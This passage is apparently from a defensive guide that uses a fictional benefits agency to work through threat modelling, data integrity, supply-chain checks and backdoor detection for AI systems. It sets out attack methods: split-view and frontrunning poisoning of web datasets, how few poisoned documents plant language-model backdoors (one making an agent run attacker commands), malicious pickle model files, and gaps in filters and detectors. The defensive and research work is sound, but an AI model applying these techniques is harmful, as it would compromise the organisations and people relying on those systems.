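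Real-world poisoning is rarer because the attacker must influence training. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service, all of which involved models that kept learning from material outsiders sent in. The example agency's classifier is less exposed than Tay was because it learns from outcomes that caseworkers record. It could still be poisoned, because claimants influence those outcomes and a criminal could bribe a caseworker.

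The taxonomy deliberately leaves out conventional attacks on the servers around a model and failures that involve no attacker. NCSC and CISA's phrase about a component that behaves unexpectedly covers the failures without an attacker. The agency needs both conventional attacks and these failures in its threat model, because a stopped payment harms a claimant whether the cause was an attack or an accident.

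### Enumerating attacks with MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, publishes ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It uses the same layout as ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks. Each column is a tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at that point, and lists the techniques for achieving it. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS* counts 16 tactics, of which 14 come from ATT&CK. The other two, found only in ATLAS, are AI Model Access, which covers how an attacker reaches a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a copy to practise on. By August 2026 the catalogue had 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, according to Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS* (2026). MITRE now updates it monthly, so the agency should note which release it used.

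The team goes through the tactics in order and asks what an attacker could do at each boundary. One helpful case study is from 2020, when Microsoft's red team (staff who attack their employer's systems to test them) targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They queried it until they could build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it mishandled, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. When the example agency's team asks who could do the same to the classifier, one member remembers the test interface, which is missing from the diagram.

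ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. The lowest grade, "feasible", means that researchers have made the technique work in an academic setting (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). Higher grades cover demonstrations on realistic systems and use by real attackers. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users sort the matrix by grade. The grades help with scoring likelihood, but the number of case studies does not indicate how often attacks happen. The Microsoft case was an exercise, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that several of the evasion entries were researchers' demonstrations that led to no attack in the wild, although CyberDefenders calls the case studies real attacks on real systems.

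A benefits agency will find less in ATLAS about ordinary lying. The investigator may get more from MITRE's separate Fight Fraud Framework, which gives fraud and cyber teams a shared description of fraudsters' tactics.

### The agency's threat table

The team agrees what the scores mean before it scores anything. A likelihood of 1 means that an attack succeeds against the existing controls about once in a hundred years. Each further point means ten times as often, so 3 is once a year and 5 is a hundred times a year. An impact of 1 means that about ten claims are wrongly decided, delayed or exposed, and each further point means ten times as many, up to 100,000 at 5.

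The data team also wants to download a free model that turns scanned letters into text, and the threat model covers that model before anyone installs it. The scores below are the fictional team's estimates from October 2026.

| Threat | NIST class | Likelihood | Impact | Product | Claims affected a year, on average | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraud ring learns what the classifier ranks low and writes claims to match | Evasion | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1,000 | Full review of a random sample of low-ranked claims |
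| Someone using a caseworker's account records false outcomes before retraining | Targeted poisoning | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1,000 | A second person checks unusual outcomes before training |
| The downloaded text-reading model carries malicious code | Supply-chain model poisoning | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1,000 | Scan the file and open it in isolation |
| Instructions hidden in an uploaded letter distort the assistant's summaries | Indirect prompt injection | 3 | 2 | 6 | 100 | Caseworkers check income and dates in the original |
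| An employee queries the classifier to recover details of past claimants | Data reconstruction | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 | Limit and log queries |
| A contractor leaves a file of claims in unprotected storage | Outside the taxonomy | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1,000 | Block copying of claims off the training servers |
| Intruders enter through the contractor's old file-transfer portal and steal records | Outside the taxonomy | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10,000 | Replace the portal |
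| A redesigned claim form makes the classifier misrank claims for weeks | Outside the taxonomy | 3 | 4 | 12 | 10,000 | Weekly comparison with manual rankings |

Plain malfunction has the highest product, and none of the top three threats involves an attack on the model. Another agency could score its threats quite differently, but a team working only from a catalogue of attacks on AI would have left out all three.

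### Why multiplying the scores misleads

Many risk registers multiply a likelihood score by an impact score and sort by the result. In the example agency's table, the fraud ring, the false outcomes, the malicious download and the careless contractor would each affect about 1,000 claims a year on average, yet their products range from 5 to 9. This method can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Hidden instructions score 6, with one event a year that affects 100 claims. The malicious download scores 5, although one event a century that affects 100,000 claims averages 1,000 a year.

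Each point on the scale stands for a tenfold increase, so the scores are logarithms. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, so a team that uses this scale should add the scores. Hidden instructions then score 5 and the download 6, which is the right order. If a team never defines its scale, 4 means only "more than 3", and neither the sum nor the product has a clear meaning. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such grids can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is often the case in security.

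An average is also not enough, because the agency could handle 1,000 scattered errors a year through its normal appeals process but might not recover public trust after losing 100,000 files at once. Unlike the probability of a flood, the probability of an attack depends on the defences, because a fraud ring that meets a new check will try something else. The rows also affect one another, since an intruder who enters through the portal could then alter the outcome records.

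The example agency therefore sorts threats by average harm, separately discusses every threat with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems, and records disagreements. When the data scientist gives poisoning a likelihood of 1 and the investigator gives it a 3, their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. Recording a 2 would hide this difference, which may exist because one of them knows something the other doesn't.

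### Controls and accepted risk

Each control needs an owner and a test, and the team should estimate how much it achieves. For example, suppose 8,000 of a day's 10,000 claims rank low and caseworkers fully examine 100 of those, chosen at random. Each low-ranked claim then has a 1.25 per cent chance of selection. If a fraud ring has placed 100 false claims in that group, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 72 per cent. On average, though, it will include only one or two, and the caseworker still has to recognise the fraud. The review is a good way to discover that a ring exists, but it stops few of the ring's payments, so the agency also needs a way to trace related claims.

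Defences inside the model deserve more scepticism. Vassilev and colleagues report that widely used machine learning algorithms have no security proofs, unlike some cryptography, and that one group of researchers broke 13 published defences against evasion. They recommend treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the damage an attacker can do by controlling a model's output. That favours controls that still work after someone has fooled the model, such as the caseworker's check of the original payslip.

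For each threat, the team records the remaining risk, who accepts it and until when. The entry for hidden instructions might read: "Caseworkers check income and dates, but a summary could still omit something less prominent. The deputy director for benefits accepts this risk until 30 June, or until the assistant gains any ability to act, if that is sooner." The person who signs should have the power to pay for a repair or switch the system off, which the head of the data team lacks. NIST's taxonomy makes no recommendation on how much risk is tolerable, so the deputy director can't cite it to justify accepting a risk.

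The agency can use the same entries to decide what to ask of its supplier. It needs notice before the language model changes, results from tests using documents with hidden instructions, and access to logs after an incident. It needs these much more than a general assurance that the supplier follows good practice.

### Reviews, and the alert of November 2026

An annual review is too slow on its own. The example agency also reopens the threat model when it changes a claim form or data source, when a supplier replaces a model, when a control fails its test, after any incident, and when an official warning contradicts one of the threat model's assumptions. As with the authorisation to operate, routine monthly retraining doesn't trigger a review if its test results stay within agreed limits.

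Giving the assistant tools would count, because if it could send letters or change payment dates, hidden instructions could do far more than spoil a summary. The team would then have to raise that impact score. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued guidance in spring 2026 advising organisations to introduce agents gradually and keep assessing them against evolving threat models.

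On 30 November 2026, CISA issued the kind of warning that should force a review of the threat model. It had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that uses language models to automate stages of an intrusion. According to MeriTalk, the victims included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but CISA gave no number and named no agency. CISA said the frameworks let attackers work faster, against more organisations and by more routes at once, but do not change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target.

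The FBI had given more detail in a 13 November alert about one framework, ARTEX. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and the tool was particularly effective against overlooked systems such as supplier portals and legacy services, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026). Florian Roth of Nextron Systems argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers used to be scarce and focused on valuable targets, whereas software agents can examine everyone's forgotten systems. His argument fits the FBI's description, though it is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

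Reports of individual attacks on governments vary in quality. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that a nearly autonomous attack in July 2026 mapped 21 connected government systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026). Tenable has an interest in the subject because it sells security products. Press reports have also linked ARTEX to a breach of an unclassified system used by the CIA, but the method of intrusion remains unclear, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026). In both cases the reported targets were ordinary systems and records, not AI models.

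The example agency doesn't add a row for ARTEX, because the route it would take is already in the table. The team had given the contractor's portal a likelihood of 2, partly because hardly anyone knew it existed. That reason no longer holds, so the team raises the likelihood to 3. The average rises from 10,000 claims a year to 100,000, and the agency moves the portal's replacement from the next financial year to the current month.

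The team also finds that it had assumed the contractor would respond to an attack quickly enough. The contract allows four hours, and some of the intrusions the FBI described took less time than that. CISA recommends naming people with authority to contain an attack, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body quoted by Help Net Security, lists approval chains among the hardest gaps for defenders to close. The agency therefore authorizes its duty engineer to cut the contractor's connection at night without asking anyone.

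### How much threat modelling finds

The best evidence on threat modelling from a public body comes from New York City's Cyber Command, which defends the city's systems. Stevens and colleagues taught a threat modelling method to 25 of its staff (*The Battle for New York*, 2018), and 20 were still using it regularly a month later. After 120 days, the measures those staff designed had blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and dealt with three vulnerabilities in public-facing servers. The study had no comparison group, so some of this might have happened anyway.

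Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured what teams overlook in *A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique* (2015). They had 57 master's students apply STRIDE, a method built on six categories of threat, and compared the results with a reference analysis. Few of the threats the students listed were wrong, but they missed more threats than they found. Professionals might do better. The study did not involve a machine learning system, and teams have less experience with those, so it would be optimistic to expect more complete results.

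The method itself leaves some gaps. A team can't analyse a system that isn't on its diagram, such as a public chatbot into which a hurried caseworker pastes medical letters. A threat model also records how the system is meant to work. It may state that the service account cannot write to the weights, but only a test like the assessor's will show whether that is true. Teams can also use a catalogue as a substitute for thought. The consultancy Thoughtworks says in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that, in its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. ATLAS supplies that vocabulary, but a team can treat its 101 techniques as a checkbox exercise too.

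The example agency can estimate how many threats it has missed, with little extra work, by asking a second group to build a threat model without seeing the first. If the second group lists six threats and four of them are among the original eight, it has found half of the first group's threats. If it has also found half of all threats, there are about 12 in total. The two lists together contain ten, so both groups have missed about two. This estimate assumes that the groups work independently, but they won't be fully independent because they share an employer and probably a threat catalogue. They are likely to overlook the same threats, so the true number missed is probably higher.

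## Securing the data that trains and feeds the model

One threat in the example agency's table requires no machine learning skill. Someone uses a caseworker's account to record false outcomes shortly before the monthly retraining, and the classifier learns from them. Someone could also alter the records later, because the training account copies them to a contractor's servers and the data team stores a version each month that stays on disk until staff delete it.

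The main official advice on protecting this data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which NSA wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cyber authorities of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary, though CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* encourages federal agencies to adopt it. The guidance recommends ten practices and covers three risk areas: the data supply chain (data that other people collected), maliciously modified data, and drift.

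| Practice | What the example agency could do |
|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and track provenance, the record of where data came from and what has happened to it | Store the caseworker, date and source system with every outcome |
| Verify integrity in storage and transit | Compare hashes before and after each copy |
| Sign data and every revision | Have the claims division sign each monthly set |
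| Use trusted infrastructure | Train on isolated servers that verify every request |
| Classify data and control access | Protect rankings and summaries as strictly as the claims |
| Encrypt data | Encrypt claims on disk and on the network |
| Store data securely | Use storage that meets the federal encryption standard |
| Use privacy-preserving techniques | Mask names and addresses before training |
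| Delete data securely | Erase the contractor's drives before anyone reuses them |
| Keep reassessing the risk | Reopen the threat model when a data source changes |

Most of these practices keep outsiders away from the data or reveal changes to it, but they offer much less protection against false outcomes recorded by an authorized account.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

The agency can detect changes to its data with the same kind of cryptographic hash it uses for the classifier's weights. If someone changes one outcome among the 300,000 claims, the hash changes completely, and with a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. The claims division computes the hash before the monthly copy, and the training account computes it again afterwards. If the two values match, the file did not change during the copy. However, an intruder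 who can replace the file can often also replace a hash stored beside it.

A digital signature closes that gap. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Her software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the file. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file. The signature shows whose key was used to sign this exact version, but not whether the key was stolen or whether the signer checked the file. NSA advises organisations to sign the original data and to have each person who revises it sign the revision.

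An append-only log records the order of these changes, and each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone rewrites March's entry, its hash no longer matches the one in April's entry, and anyone who checks can see the mismatch. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recompute every later entry, so the agency should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the data team, such as its inspector general. NSA recommends checking the database's certificate before each training run, and stopping the run for a full audit if the check fails.

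None of these tools can show that the data was accurate when it was signed. Suppose a bribed caseworker marks a false claim as valid. The hash shows only that the record hasn't changed since, the signature that the claims division approved it, and the log when it was added. Investigators can still use these records later to find every outcome entered from that account and every model trained on them (the playbook section covers recovery). The same limit applies to the documents the assistant reads. If the portal hashes each payslip on arrival, the agency can prove in an appeal that it summarised the file the claimant sent, but not that the payslip is genuine.

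Strict hash checks also raise false alarms. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) re-examined a 2018 collection of 3.3 million captioned images and found that about 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites resize and re-encode images for ordinary reasons, and a strict check would have discarded more than half of the images still online. Two older collections came with hashes, but most of the tools people used to download them ignored the hashes. The example agency would have similar trouble if its scanning software recompressed old letters. It should log each conversion and hash the result, or staff will get used to dismissing mismatches.

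### Data from the open web

The agency's classifier learns from the agency's own database, but suppliers train language models largely on text from the web. NSA describes two ways to poison datasets collected from the web.

The first, split-view poisoning, affects datasets that list web addresses instead of storing copies of the content. A curator looks at an image and adds its address to the list. If the website's registration later lapses, someone else can buy the name and change what people receive when they download the dataset. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of either of two datasets, each with hundreds of millions of images, for $60. They searched two collections for signs of such an attack and found none. They also warned the maintainers, and six datasets then added hashes of their images. The $60 estimate predates those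 defences.

In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker times a malicious edit to land just before a snapshot is taken. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles on a known schedule, and an edit captured in one stays there permanently, even if moderators remove it from the live article within minutes. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles this way. They based the estimate on past edit records, without changing any page, and expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker below that figure. They proposed two defences, which NSA repeats: randomising the order of the snapshot, or delaying it while moderators review recent edits. They estimated that a one-day window would let moderators reverse 90 per cent of malicious edits, compared with 50 per cent for a five-minute window.

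The example agency has the same weakness if it retrains on the last day of every month. A false outcome recorded that afternoon reaches the classifier before a supervisor or an appeal can correct it. The agency could take its snapshot, wait two weeks, apply signed corrections and then train. The classifier would learn about a new kind of fraud two weeks later, which the fraud investigator may consider too long a delay.

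Crawled web pages that no one has curated are harder to protect because there is no trusted original to compare them with. The NSA advises organisations that lack the resources to check such data not to use it for now.

### How many poisoned records are enough

Earlier studies of poisoned language models assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

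The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per weight, so the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, which planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared. They also tried half and double the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

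The backdoor did not take hold with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though they made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors in fine-tuning, also notes that tens of poisoned samples were often enough in earlier work.

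These results weaken the NSA's suggestion, made five months earlier, to add clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples so that the model forgets them. In the experiments, 20 times as much clean data gave no protection. Training on clean data after the poisoning did slowly weaken another backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German, but the speed varied for reasons the team could not explain.

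The study is limited because gibberish is easy to teach and does little harm, and because Souly and colleagues did not check whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen material into a training set, rather than producing enough of it.

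Two studies from 2026 address parts of this, though neither repeats the original design. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous backdoor, which made an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text used to train three models of up to 4 billion weights, and the backdoor survived when they turned each model into an agent using only clean data. When the trigger looked like an ordinary file path, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with 10.5 per cent when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on normal tasks, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

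Hu and colleagues also tested the rare trigger with far fewer documents. With 2,500, ten times the number in the 2025 study, the command appeared on 1.4 per cent of prompts. This result comes from a single training run. It seems that 250 documents is not a general threshold and that harmful actions require many more.

Evidence conflicts on how model size affects poisoning. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor was stronger in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models lost more of a planted preference for one company over a rival during later training. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one about ten times its size kept under 15 per cent. The results may differ because one study planted a response to a trigger and the other a general preference. All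 the models tested were far smaller than those a supplier would sell to a government.

For the example agency, 0.1 per cent of the retraining set is 300 claims, or ten a day among 10,000. An organised ring with access to one caseworker's account could plausibly manage that. But there are several reasons not to apply the language-model results directly to the classifier:

- A language model has billions of weights in which to store a rare association. A small classifier might average the same pattern away, or it might sort claims into narrow groups and learn a false rule from a few dozen records.
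- The attacker can write anything in a web document, whereas a claim has fixed fields and the caseworker picks the outcome from a short list.
- If the data team trains a new classifier from scratch every month on new claims, the attacker has to poison the data again each time.

The type of damage also matters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured the general loss of quality in language models and found that it depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, not on a fixed number of poisoned examples. The loss is roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a vary with the model and how long it has trained. If the classifier behaves similarly, 300 false outcomes would barely affect its overall accuracy but could still change how it ranks one landlord's tenants.

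The agency can train spare copies of the classifier on data with 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 deliberately false outcomes for one group of claims, and see how many it takes to change that group's ranking. This takes a few extra training runs and provides a figure from the agency's own system for the threat table.

### Filtering, and where it fails

NSA recommends using anomaly detection to remove suspicious records before every training run. The best measurements of filtering come from web text. Graf and colleagues simulated planting comments on web pages and passed the results through model developers' standard filters. The filters let through 5.5 per cent of the comments that a crawler had captured. Most pages have no comment section, so only about 0.13 per cent of all attempts would have reached a training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents,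 which is feasible with automated posting.

The filters select for well-formed prose rather than detecting malice. Only 7.2 per cent of genuine comments passed them, and a false statement can pass if it is well written. Graf and colleagues also tested software that rewrites training text in new words. It removed crude poison such as gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary prose was both harder to filter and more effective than poison that imitated a conversation. They conclude that a filter would need to catch nearly all the poison. A filter that stops 99 per cent of 25,000 poisoned documents still lets 250 through.

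In the agency's claims data, false alarms would be the larger problem. Suppose 300 of the 300,000 claims have false outcomes, and a filter catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 270 poisoned claims and 2,997 clean ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct, and 30 poisoned claims still get through. If the data team deletes everything the filter flags, it loses nearly 3,000 clean claims, mostly from people with unusual incomes, households or illnesses, and the classifier would then be least reliable for those people. If caseworkers review the flags instead, at ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 540 hours a month.

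Comparing each account with its own history would probably work better than checking the dataset as a whole. Across the whole dataset, 300 altered outcomes change the share of claims marked as false by at most 0.1 percentage points, which nobody would notice. But if all 300 were recorded in one month through the account of a caseworker who decides 20 claims a day, or about 400 a month, they would make up three-quarters of that account's outcomes, and the comparison would expose them. An attacker could avoid the check by spreading the changes over many accounts, but would then need access to all of them.

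NSA also says that slow changes in the data are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be poisoning. That is a reasonable first guess, but it would mislead the example agency in two cases. A redesigned claim form can change the data overnight without any attack, and a fraud ring can poison the data gradually by adding ten false outcomes a day.

### Learning from the model's own decisions

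The classifier can corrupt its own training data without an attacker. On a typical day it ranks 2,000 claims high and 8,000 low. Suppose that 4 per cent of the claims in each group are false, so the ranking is useless. Caseworkers fully examine all 2,000 high-ranked claims and find 80 false ones. They also examine the random sample of 100 low-ranked claims described in the threat model and find four. If the data team treats the 7,900 unexamined claims as sound, the records show a false-claim rate of 4 per cent in the high group and 0.05 per cent in the low group. The records then appear to confirm the ranking, and the next classifier learns from them that the high group is 80 times as risky.

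To break this loop, the agency has to record how thoroughly someone examined each claim and why. It can then leave unexamined claims out of the training set and give each sampled claim a weight of 80, because the 100 sampled claims represent 8,000. The four false claims then count as 320, which is 4 per cent of 8,000, and the two groups look the same again. Caseworkers shouldn't know which claims came from the sample, because they may check a claim less carefully if they know the classifier ranked it low.

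The weighting makes the random sample a better target for poisoning. Four false outcomes there have the same weight as 320 elsewhere, so a second person should check every outcome in the sample, not just the unusual ones. This adds 100 checks a day. NSA says feedback data needs the same security as the original training data, but does not discuss how a model's decisions determine which outcomes staff record.

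### Personal records inside the model

The easiest way to limit what a trained model can reveal about claimants is to leave unnecessary fields out of its training data. The classifier doesn't need names, so the agency can replace them with realistic substitutes, though a birth date, postcode and rare illness together may still identify someone. NSA also lists federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their records. This could help regional benefits offices that aren't allowed to exchange files, but it offers little to an agency that already holds all its claims in one database.

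Differential privacy is the only one of these techniques with a mathematical guarantee. The training process adds random noise, so that the result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results:

P(result in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, given D′)

The privacy budget, ε, sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including a claimant's data can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. The budget adds up each time the same person's data is used. If the agency trains a model at ε = 0.1 every month for a year, a claimant who appears in all twelve training sets has a combined ε of 1.2, and including their data can make a result up to about 3.3 times as likely.

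The noise added for differential privacy reduces accuracy, most of all for small groups. Suppose the agency publishes a count in which each person appears once. At ε = 0.1, the standard method shifts the count by an average of ten, up or down. That makes no practical difference to a count of 300,000, but it is a quarter of a group of 40 people with a rare illness. Training a classifier involves many noisy steps instead of one count, but the trade-off between privacy and accuracy is similar. NSA acknowledges this trade-off and the extra computing that privacy techniques require, without giving figures. The agency would have to train its classifier with and without the noise and compare the errors for each group of claimants, because an overall average would hide the larger errors for small groups.

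Deletion is the last stage, and it conflicts with the append-only log. NSA accepts that organisations may need to delete old material from such a database. One solution is to keep only hashes in the log and store the claims elsewhere, so that staff can delete a claim without breaking the chain. However, anyone can work out a short value, such as a birth date, from its hash by hashing every possible value and looking for a match. The agency should therefore add a long random value to each record before hashing it, and delete that value along with the claim.

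NSA recommends overwriting a drive, erasing its storage blocks or destroying its encryption key before the drive is reused or discarded. The contractor owns the training servers, so the agency's contract has to require this, including for backups. Deleting a claim does not change models already trained on it. After a year the agency may hold twelve sets of old weights, each of which could still reveal something about a claimant whose file has been deleted, so its deletion schedule has to cover the weights too.

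## Vetting models, software and suppliers from outside

The example agency wants to download a free text-reading model. Someone else collected the training data, so the agency can't sign the records or ask who labelled them. It can only find out who made the model, examine the finished files and limit what they can do on its network. It can't examine the assistant's files, because the supplier keeps them, so it has to rely on a contract.

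The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published the main official guidance on this problem with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance covers six parts of the supply chain: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. It is voluntary, and each organisation decides which measures to take first.

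### From download to approval

An engineer first checks who published the text-reading model. Anyone can open an account on a model-sharing site, and attackers sometimes pick a name one letter away from a well-known developer's, so she follows the link from the developer's own website. The most popular copy of a model is often a smaller or faster version that a volunteer has converted. To use that copy, the agency has to trust the volunteer as well as the developer.

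She then checks the publisher's signature, scans the files for malicious code, and opens them on a machine with no network connection, stored passwords or real claims. There she runs the model on invented letters and watches whether it tries to contact another computer, start another program or read files it doesn't need. This test would miss code that waits for a certain date or a network connection, so the live system needs tight restrictions too.

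If the model passes, she records the exact version and its hash in a registry. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a registry of versions that staff have verified, tested and approved. The head of IT operations approves this version only for reading letters, and the live servers load only files whose hashes are in the registry. Without that rule, a developer in a hurry could download next month's version directly and skip the process.

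The libraries that run the model go through similar checks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI library, and its users unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware.

### Model files that run code when opened

Developers have distributed many models in pickle, a format built into the Python programming language. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and some of those instructions call functions. These calls normally help recreate the model's tables of weights, but an attacker can use them to run commands when someone loads the file, before the model is even used. The commands run with all of that person's access.

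Weights-only formats such as safetensors avoid this. The file starts with an index that gives the name, size and position of each table, and the rest is numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises using such formats where possible because they rarely have significant downsides.

For older files, some loading programs also have a weights-only setting that blocks most pickle instructions. This is a weaker safeguard because the program has to recognise everything dangerous, and several major AI libraries have had critical flaws in how they open files.

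Scanners have a similar weakness. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported two models on the sharing site Hugging Face with hidden code that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that opened them. The site's scanner had flagged neither because someone had deliberately damaged the files. Python executes the instructions in a pickle file one at a time, so it ran the malicious ones before it reached the damage, but the scanner could not analyse a broken file. The models looked more like a trial of the method than an attack on real users, and Hugging Face removed them.

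Many scanners search for functions known to be dangerous, so they can miss new methods of attack. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, where antivirus software may not scan, although another program then has to extract and run them. Model packages often include scripts too, and a weights-only format does not protect against those. The engineer should review any script as ordinary software or refuse it.

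If a model exists only as a pickle file, she can convert it on the isolated machine and keep only the converted copy. The conversion removes the file's instructions but keeps the weights, including any backdoor the model learned in training.

### Signatures and bills of materials

A model usually arrives as a folder containing several files of weights, some settings and the table used to divide text into tokens. To sign the model, the publisher hashes every file, lists the hashes and signs the list, so verification fails if any file changes. An engineer checking the signature has to get the public key from somewhere other than the download page, because an intruder who controls that page could post their own key.

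As with signed claims data, a valid signature doesn't rule out earlier poisoning, because a publisher who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will still sign the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also suggests reproducible builds, in which users rebuild a product from its components and compare checksums. That can work for ordinary software, but for a large model the agency would have to pay for the training again, and tiny numerical differences between runs would usually change the checksum.

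A bill of materials for AI lists what went into a model, in a form that software can search. The allied guidance tells organisations to require one alongside the bill of materials for software, but doesn't specify a full set of fields. TechInformed notes that it refers readers to a format called CycloneDX, which has fields for a model's datasets, design, test results and limitations. The example agency's entry for the text-reading model could look like this:

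| Field | Entry | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Name, version and hash | Text reader 2.1, with the hash of each file | Do we run the affected version? |
| Publisher and signing key | A university laboratory | Whom do we call, and is the key still safe? |
| Parent model | A general image model, fine-tuned on letters | Did our model inherit a flaw? |
| Training data | A public set of scanned forms, and 2 million pages from unnamed sources | Did it learn from data now known to be poisoned? |
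| Software libraries | 41 libraries, with versions | Does a flaw in a library affect us? |
| Known limits | Poor on handwriting | Are we using it for something it does badly? |
| Where it runs | One document server | What do we disconnect? |

The agency has to fill in the last row itself. The list is most useful when someone announces a flaw. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging library built into many products, and organisations spent weeks finding out whether their systems contained it. An agency with a searchable list can find out in minutes.

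Poisoned models are harder to trace than ordinary software flaws. Those flaws get public identifiers that a program can match against the list, but a poisoned model or dataset often has none, which is why Lai and Spring called for such identifiers in their post for CISA. The list also contains only what the publisher knows and is willing to disclose. If someone poisoned those 2 million pages from unnamed sources, the entry won't help anyone discover it.

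### Searching a finished model for backdoors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors in models after training. For each round of testing, NIST trained clean and poisoned models, gave the research teams some to practise on, and ran their detectors on others the teams had never seen.

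The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

The TrojAI teams settled on two approaches to detecting backdoors, weight analysis and trigger inversion (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*). Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. One team's version scored between 0.72 and 0.99 across seven rounds, and did worst in object detection and one of the three malware rounds. It was generally less accurate on larger models, which have more room to hide a backdoor. Trigger inversion runs the model and tries to work backwards to the input that sets off the hidden behaviour.

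The team that won the language-model rounds searched for the planted response instead of the trigger. Its detector, BAIT, tries each word in the model's vocabulary as the first word of a response and checks whether the model goes on to produce one fixed sentence with unusual certainty. BAIT scored a perfect 1 in NIST's language-model tests.

That result depended heavily on the test, which included a poisoned model only if it responded to every trigger more than 95 per cent of the time. When evaluators took four detectors with perfect scores and ran them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. An attacker who can submit claims every day could accept a trigger that works half the time. The same change had less effect in an earlier round on question answering, where the median drop in score was less than 0.05.

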